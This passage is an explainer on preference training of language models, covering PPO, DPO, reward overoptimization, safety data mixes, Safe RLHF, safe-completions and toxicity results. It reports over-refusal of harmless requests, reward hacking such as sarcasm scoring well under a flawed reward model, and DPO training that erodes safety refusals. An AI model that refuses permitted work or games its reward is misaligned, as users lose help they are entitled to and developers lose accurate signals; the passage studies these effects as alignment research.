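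In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. This ideal model, $\pi^*$, multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

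For the two kinds of note:

| | Civil | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward | +1 | −1 |
| Reference probability × $e^{r/\beta}$, with β = 1 | 2.175 | 0.074 |
| New probability, β = 1 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| New probability, β = 0.5 | 0.9954 | 0.0046 |

Halving $\beta$ makes the abusive note about seven times rarer. But $e^{r/\beta}$ is above zero for any finite reward, so the tuned model can still give any answer that the reference model could give. In 25 attempts, the number the RealToxicityPrompts test uses, the chance of at least one abusive note is 56% for a model with a 3.3% rate and 11% for a model with a 0.46% rate.

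If the judges put helpfulness first and the reward model learned to score dangerous instructions above a refusal, the same training would make dangerous instructions more common.

### What one PPO update does

No one can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead approach it in small steps with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. One round goes roughly as follows:

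1. The system draws a batch of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage, and they needed no human labels.
2. The model in training writes an answer to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores each finished answer. At every token, the system also subtracts $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the current model's probability and the reference model's.
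4. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The reward actually earned minus this estimate is the advantage.
5. The optimizer makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the value function correctly predicts an average reward of 0.6 for the flatmate prompt. The civil note has a reward of 1, so its advantage is 0.4. The abusive note has a reward of −1, so its advantage is −1.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from each abusive note four times as strongly as it pushes the model toward each civil one.

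Large pushes can damage a model, so the usual version of PPO limits how much it gains from any one round. With $\rho$ for a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and $A$ for the advantage, it maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any $\rho$ outside the stated range with the nearest limit. If a whole note counted as one token and $\epsilon$ were 0.2, the objective would stop rewarding further reductions once the abusive note's probability had fallen from 0.20 to 0.16. In the next round, the model writes new answers and the process repeats. Clipping limits how far each step moves the model from a recent version, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model.

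PPO learns only from answers that the model writes during training. Once abusive notes make up only 0.46% of its answers to this prompt, or about one in 220, PPO rarely has one to penalize, so it is hard to reduce the rate further. This is one reason to include training prompts that provoke harmful answers.

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their models worse at some standard language tests. They therefore trained their final InstructGPT models with an extra term in the objective that rewards them for predicting ordinary training text, as base models are trained to do.

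### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues saw that they could run the formula for the best model backwards. Instead of starting with rewards and finding the ideal probabilities, they solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, then takes the place of the ideal one. Let $\Delta(y)$ stand for the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the model in training:

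$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Substituting the difference between the two rewards into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

This is the loss for a reward model whose score is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability. The language model is both the reward model and the model being trained. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or a value function, and doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

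DPO works with the log-probability of an exact text. Any particular wording of a note is very unlikely, even if civil notes as a group are common, so these numbers are far below zero. Here is an invented case with $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues:

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil note (chosen) | −30 | −28 | +2 |
| Abusive note (rejected) | −34 | −44 | −10 |

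Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After training, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2. Since $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, the loss falls to 0.26.

Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that depends on how badly the model ranks the pair. In this case the weight falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.23. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

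In their experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Its Reddit summaries had a 61% win rate against human-written ones, compared with 57% for PPO's, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the experiments covered film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue but did not measure toxicity.

The two routes have the same ideal solution under the Bradley-Terry model. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to versions with extra corrections. Actual training runs may not reach that solution. During PPO, the reward model keeps scoring new answers from the current model, so it can penalize a new kind of abuse if one appears. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that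 DPO's KL constraint is only implicit, through the reference model's probabilities. The loss contains those probabilities only for the answers in the pairs, so it does not directly restrain anything else the model might write.

### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall even when both notes become less likely. If the civil note's log-probability fell by 3 and the abusive note's by 15, the gap would still be 12 and the loss still 0.26. The lost probability would go to other answers, which no judge had compared with these two.

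Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to other civil notes. To find out where it goes, they trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Google's Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to as low as 0.44 on average, and affirmative words such as "yes" and "Yeah" were among those that gained most. The update follows the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two answers. Because the answers mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one vector from the other can cancel much of their shared meaning, and the update can then favor words that mean the opposite.

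The researchers then showed that this can undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two answers to every request in a test set called SORRY-Bench, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training had made one refusal less likely in order to favor another, and much of the lost probability had gone to harmful answers. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

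Changing the data fixed the problem. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar its two answers were in the model's internal representations and kept only the 5% with the lowest similarity. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models avoided displacement too. A civil note and an abusive note likewise make a useful pair because they differ in the quality that the developer wants to change.

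Other researchers also find that chosen answers often lose probability, but explain it differently. One argument applies when the reference model was first trained to imitate the chosen answers. The average change in log-probability over texts drawn from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews this argument and describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most answers to the one that was already most likely. If that answer is abusive, training on other pairs could make it more common.

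Once a chosen answer starts to lose probability, it tends to keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified loss function that strengthens the penalty as a chosen answer becomes less likely, the figure was 4.21%. A developer can therefore catch the problem early by tracking the chosen answers' probabilities as well as the training loss.

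DPO has improved many models' general performance, so displacement is not always a reason to avoid it. Displacement does more damage where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Refusals of dangerous requests may be similarly vulnerable.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

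RLHF has a different weakness because its reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, and the language model learns to exploit any difference between the two. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted their contractors' choices about 72% of the time. Some of the wrong predictions reflect disagreement between contractors, but others are mistakes that training can amplify.

Consider a third kind of note: "What a joy to share a sink with such a free spirit! Thank you, thank you, thank you." Judges would find it contemptuous and score it −1, like the abusive note. But the reward model has learned to associate thanks with civility, and it gives the sarcastic note 3. The reference model writes one only 1% of the time. Applying the formula for the best model with smaller and smaller values of $\beta$ gives:

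| | Civil | Abusive | Sarcastic | Average score from the reward model | Average score from the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| β = 1 | 89% | 3% | 8% | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.5 | 59% | 0.3% | 41% | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.4% | near 0% | 99.6% | 2.99 | −0.99 |

Light training improves the notes. Heavier training almost eliminates open abuse but replaces it with sarcasm. The reward model's score rises throughout, even as the sarcasm appears, and a toxicity classifier that looks for rude words would probably miss the sarcasm too.

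Researchers at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to score every version of a model would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model to score well on the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the large one as a stand-in for true quality.

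The true score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on such things as the reward model's size. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.5, the true score would peak at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and return to its starting level at about 55. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimize more.

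Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a similar minimum applies to a single quality such as abusiveness. If it does, a reward model trained on a large dataset with only a few hundred comparisons about abuse may learn a good deal about style but very little about harm.

Their results also raise doubts about the KL penalty as a safeguard. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings, and note that PPO's limit on each step already slowed the drift. Still, a developer who relies on the penalty needs to choose $\beta$ by checking answers with people or an independent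 test, because the reward model's score doesn't show when the true score has peaked.

More comparisons allow a developer to push harder, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 12%. Allowing more divergence than $\log M$ supports brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

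Both studies probably overestimate how well human data would work, because their simulated judges apply one consistent standard. Human annotators can share a bias, such as marking African American English as offensive, and with more of their judgements the reward model would only reproduce that bias more accurately. Chen and colleagues also consider sabotage, in which annotators mark hate speech as the better answer. They propose a training method that estimates which labels are wrong and reduces their influence.

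DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula of Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. With or without a reward model, over-optimization often makes answers longer, because judges often favor detailed answers and models learn to write long ones whether or not the detail is useful. To counter this, Chen and colleagues subtract a small amount of reward for every token. In the 2024 experiments, however, a length correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse, possibly because training exploits some other flaw when it can no longer exploit length.

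A model trained to avoid harmful output often learns to refuse as a shortcut to high reward. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons in which the refusal was preferred will score refusals highly even for harmless requests, so developers need to weigh harmlessness against usefulness.

### Which methods developers use

Both routes remain in use, and many developers combine parts of them. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe DPO as a standard method, widely adopted for production-scale models. They report that OpenAI offers it through its fine-tuning API for the GPT-4.1 series, so customers can supply comparisons while OpenAI holds the weights. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 models with a variant that takes into account how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one.

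Researchers have proposed dozens of other variants, many to prevent displacement or over-optimization. The evidence that they improve on the original is mixed. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after Li corrected for the number of tests. The paper's training runs included a supervised fine-tuning term, and the chosen answers' scores stayed roughly flat instead of falling. That fits the results of Razin and colleagues, but the paper had no run without the term for comparison. Developers who want fewer abusive answers have better evidence for choosing pairs that differ clearly in abusiveness than for switching to a newer loss.

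## Balancing harmlessness against usefulness

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" is harmless but useless, and training that rewards only harmlessness pushes models towards this kind of evasion. Developers have tried several ways to teach models to be cautious about dangerous requests without making them refuse harmless ones.

### What Anthropic found in 2022

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in their reward models. They trained each model on about 42,000 comparisons and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below 50%, the accuracy of guessing, on the other kind. Doing what the user asks tends to win a comparison about helpfulness but lose one about harm.

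Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could do well on both, and large models did best. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so can apply a different standard to each. Other goals did not conflict in this way. For example, adding comparisons of summaries did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness or harmlessness.

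The same tension appeared in the chat models the team trained with these rewards. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Once a model can recognize and decline harmful requests, it can gain little more on harmlessness.

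Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, the data seldom contained a very good response to learn from. The researchers wanted a model that acted like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Their final models were very helpful, and much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone.

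### Llama 2's two reward models

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, chose the safer of two answers and labelled each one safe or unsafe. In 18% of these comparisons only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The team left out any comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. This removes mistakes, but also cases where the annotator found the safe answer needlessly cautious.

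When annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the two reward models picked the same answer at these rates:

| | Safety comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness reward model | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Unlike Anthropic's models, neither Meta's helpfulness model nor its safety model did worse than chance on the other's data. One likely reason is that Meta mixed the two kinds of data. About a tenth of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, and the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons.

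Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer. With $S$ for an answer's safety score and $H$ for its helpfulness score, the rule was

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } S < 0.15 \text{, or if the prompt is a safety prompt} \\ H & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

The "safety prompts" are those that the team had tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer. Here are some invented scores:

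| Prompt | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a birthday message for my boss" (untagged) | A friendly message | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same | A message with a slur in it | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| "How do I pick a lock?" (tagged) | Explains how, for someone locked out at home | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The same | Declines | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The rule works well for the birthday message, but for the lock it ignores the helpfulness score completely, so the refusal gets the higher score. Meta guarded against evasive answers in its annotator guidelines by asking for responses that dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then gave further information if possible. A safety reward model trained on such judgements can still score a thoughtful refusal above a curt one.

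On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. If the threshold performed the same way on untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers to them would have been scored for helpfulness instead of safety. Before training, the team rescaled the combined scores to balance them with the KL penalty.

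### How much safety data to use

Touvron and colleagues also tested the effect of adding more safety data. They trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They place this experiment in the RLHF stage but refer to their supervised fine-tuning recipe for the details, so the experiment is weak evidence about preference training.

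With more safety data, the average safety score rose sharply and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and an average can hide a small number of false refusals, so the team counted refusals separately with a classifier. They did not count a refusal as false when the model lacked the ability to do what the user asked, such as joining a video call.

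False refusals became more common as the safety data increased. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on a set of 210 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, which is a sweet. Words like "bomb" could also trigger a refusal. A published false-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the test prompts resemble harmful ones.

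A related technique had the same side effect. The team had the model answer prompts under an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction. This could worsen answers to harmless prompts and increase false refusals. Even on harmful prompts, it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague, generic concerns. The team therefore used the technique only on harmful prompts and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

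*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning models such as Meta's first LLaMA on data that included a few hundred safety demonstrations, just 3% of the examples, made them substantially safer. The models showed no significant loss on standard benchmarks of capability and helpfulness. With too much safety data, however, they began to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. The study used supervised fine-tuning without preference comparisons, so over-refusal can arise without reward models or reinforcement learning.

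### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

A developer can maximize helpfulness and set a limit on harm instead of switching between two scores. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University developed this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

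Judging helpfulness and safety separately made annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Comparisons alone would leave the cost model without a meaningful zero point, so Dai and colleagues add a term to its loss for each answer's safety label:

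$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x, y)\big), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if } y \text{ is harmful}, \; -1 \text{ if it is harmless}$$

This pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the researchers limit the average instead:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0$$

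The developer chooses $d$, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. Later papers such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead define $d$ as the highest average cost allowed, so a larger value makes the limit more lenient in those papers.

To enforce the limit, training maximizes $R - \lambda C$, still with a KL penalty. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm, and it changes as training goes on:

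$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda \,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

When the average cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ rises; when it is under, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an average cost 0.8 over the limit raises $\lambda$ to about 1.49, and one 0.4 under the limit lowers it to about 0.82.

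Consider again the customer who wants to make a neighbour's dog ill. With invented rewards and costs, the values of $R - \lambda C$ are:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives working instructions | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 | −7 |
| Declines and suggests ways to deal with the barking | 1 | −1 | 1.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Declines in one sentence | −2 | −2 | −1.4 | 0 | 8 |

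When $\lambda$, the weight on harm, is below about 0.67, the instructions score highest. When it is above about 3, the one-sentence refusal scores highest, because it carries slightly less risk than an answer with suggestions in it. The useful refusal scores highest only between those values, so a developer who fixes the weight in advance has to guess that range. In Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ rises while the model is too harmful and stops rising once the average harm score meets the limit, so it is less likely to reach values that favor refusing everything.

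Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 for comparison. Weights of 5 or more and 0.5 or less improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated their results below those of the moving multiplier.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds and added new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons.

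The rise in helpfulness suggests that the model did not become safer just by refusing everything. But the starting model was unusually easy to improve, since more than half of its answers were harmful. Some of the test prompts also came from the same red-teaming exercises as the training prompts, and every conversation had only one turn. Comparing helpfulness doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model refused.

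A limit on the average cost can still allow some very harmful answers. If 95 answers each have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which can satisfy the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews later methods that address this, including HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO keeps the original optimization problem but solves it without reinforcement learning. This also addresses a practical criticism in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), that Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and computing because developers have to train three models.

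### Safe-completions: grading the answer

Conventional refusal training teaches a model either to answer a request or to refuse it. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show this using o3, an OpenAI model that had been through refusal training. They asked it for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 gave full specifications when they phrased the request like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked it to "tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and requested the same figures.

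OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards the model for giving as much help as its safety policy allows. Training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

In the supervised stage, the researchers give a model a request together with the relevant written policy. The model reasons about the policy and then answers in full, gives only general guidance, or declines with a reason and some alternatives. Another model checks the answers against the policy and filters out unsafe ones. The researchers then train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

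In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer with a severe violation has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A minor violation only reduces the reward. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative.

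OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Models used to refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, they should refuse if the answer would make harm materially easier. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a practical guide. If the user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

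### One dual-use request under both methods

The table compares how the two methods might reward four answers to the pyrogen request. The scores are invented, and the table assumes a simple version of refusal training that rewards a model only for correctly answering or refusing.

| Answer | Refusal training, request labelled harmless | Refusal training, request labelled harmful | Safe-completion, $h \times s$ |
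|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |
| General explanation with a few specific figures | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Declines to give figures, and points to safety standards and manufacturers' data | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Refusal training rewards a response according to whether the request is labeled harmless or harmful. If the request looks harmless, a response with the full specifications gets the maximum reward. If it looks harmful, a bare refusal scores as well as a useful one, so the model has no reason to learn the useful one, which is harder. Safe-completion training does not need the label, and the useful refusal gets the highest reward.

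GPT-5 did something similar with the engineering version of the request. It declined to give specific figures, referred the user to fireworks standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. It also offered a circuit template without numbers.

For a real fireworks engineer, that answer is less useful than o3's. Safe-completion gives more help to people whose requests sound malicious, but it can give less to people who want dangerous details for legitimate reasons.

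Multiplying the scores does not remove every incentive to break the policy, either. An answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$ earns 0.7, which beats the fully compliant answer's 0.6. The method depends on the safety reward model giving low enough scores to violations that matter.

### Results against refusal training

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

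In the controlled experiment, safe-completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts and by small but significant amounts on the others. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

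The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly results from the scoring scale. A bare refusal automatically scores 1, while a refusal with safety information or relevant alternatives scores 2 or 3. The method trains models to give the second kind of refusal, so a higher score does not prove that users found the answers valuable.

Human reviewers provide a better check. Between three and five people compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer:

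| Model | Answers rated safe | Times judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together.

Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safe-completion matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

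All of these results come from OpenAI's evaluations of its own method. The controlled experiment is the best evidence for the method, because much of GPT-5's advantage over o3 may come from its greater general ability.

### Whether over-refusal has declined

The same experiments give some evidence that OpenAI's models have become less prone to over-refusal. Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose in both comparisons, and the biological set included harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score, so fewer refusals would raise the average. But better answers to questions that both models answered would also raise it, and the gain in the controlled experiment was small, so any decline in over-refusal was modest at most.

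Evidence from one developer cannot establish a trend across the industry. Ramnauth and colleagues still described over-refusal as a persistent failure in 2026.

Over-refusal is also becoming harder to count. A classifier that detects refusals may not flag an answer that offers general guidance but withholds the one figure the user needed. A developer who replaces bare refusals with partial answers can therefore report a lower over-refusal rate even though some users still don't get what they legitimately asked for. Grading how much of a harmless request the model fulfilled, as OpenAI does on a four-point scale, measures over-refusal more accurately.

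Researchers also disagree about how far to move away from refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, and agrees that training focused on refusals can be shallow and brittle. Its own method, which steers a model's internal activity as the model generates text, keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive suggestions. This suits requests that a model should clearly turn down, but a model that misjudges a harmless request will still refuse it, though more politely.

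## How much harmful output falls after training

In published experiments, preference training has reduced toxic or harmful output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 95%. Much of that variation comes from what the training comparisons measure. Toxicity barely changed when models were trained on comparisons of general quality, but it fell by at least a third when researchers built pairs to separate acceptable answers from toxic ones. Most of the controlled evidence concerns toxic wording, whereas developers of current models mainly report how often their models help with harmful requests.

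### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested three models with 175 billion parameters each: GPT-3, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, which also had preference training. The models continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with one to be as biased as possible. The researchers used Perspective to score the continuations of about 5,000 openings. Contractors rated those of 1,729 openings, but only for the first two conditions. The researchers drew openings evenly from across the toxicity scale, which makes the scores higher than in the standard test.

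These are the average scores from Perspective:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, although its average Perspective toxicity score was only 16% lower. Without an instruction, it was no less toxic than GPT-3. With the biased instruction, its average score was 40% higher than GPT-3's, and the gap was wider for the 6-billion-parameter models, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261. The contractors' ratings agreed with the Perspective results for the respectful instruction and for no instruction.

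This pattern makes sense because training rewarded InstructGPT for doing what a prompt asks, and it followed the biased instruction as readily as the respectful one. GPT-3 treats an instruction as more text to continue, so telling it to be respectful did not change its average. GPT-3's average differed by 0.05 between the two instructions, and InstructGPT's differed by 0.20.

InstructGPT's training did little to discourage offensive continuations when the model was given the opening of a text without an instruction. Its contractors had put helpfulness first, and few of their comparisons involved harm. Many of the openings were also already offensive, so an offensive continuation fitted them well.

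Contractors rated the supervised model the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its continuations least and thought they fit the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model often wrote very short or broken text, which is less likely to contain an insult. A low toxicity score can therefore mean that a model has become worse at writing.

The researchers also looked for harm in answers to ordinary customer prompts, but violent content, harmful advice and similar problems were too rare to show a significant difference between the models.

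InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. The tests use pairs of sentences written to reveal stereotypes and measure how evenly a model divides its probability between the two. The measure is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and a lower figure counts as more bias. On one of the tests, CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both averaged 0.41 without an instruction. The respectful instruction lowered GPT-3's figure to 0.36 and InstructGPT's to 0.24. But the instructed models seemed more certain of their choices whether or not those choices matched a stereotype, so the measure may partly reflect confidence.

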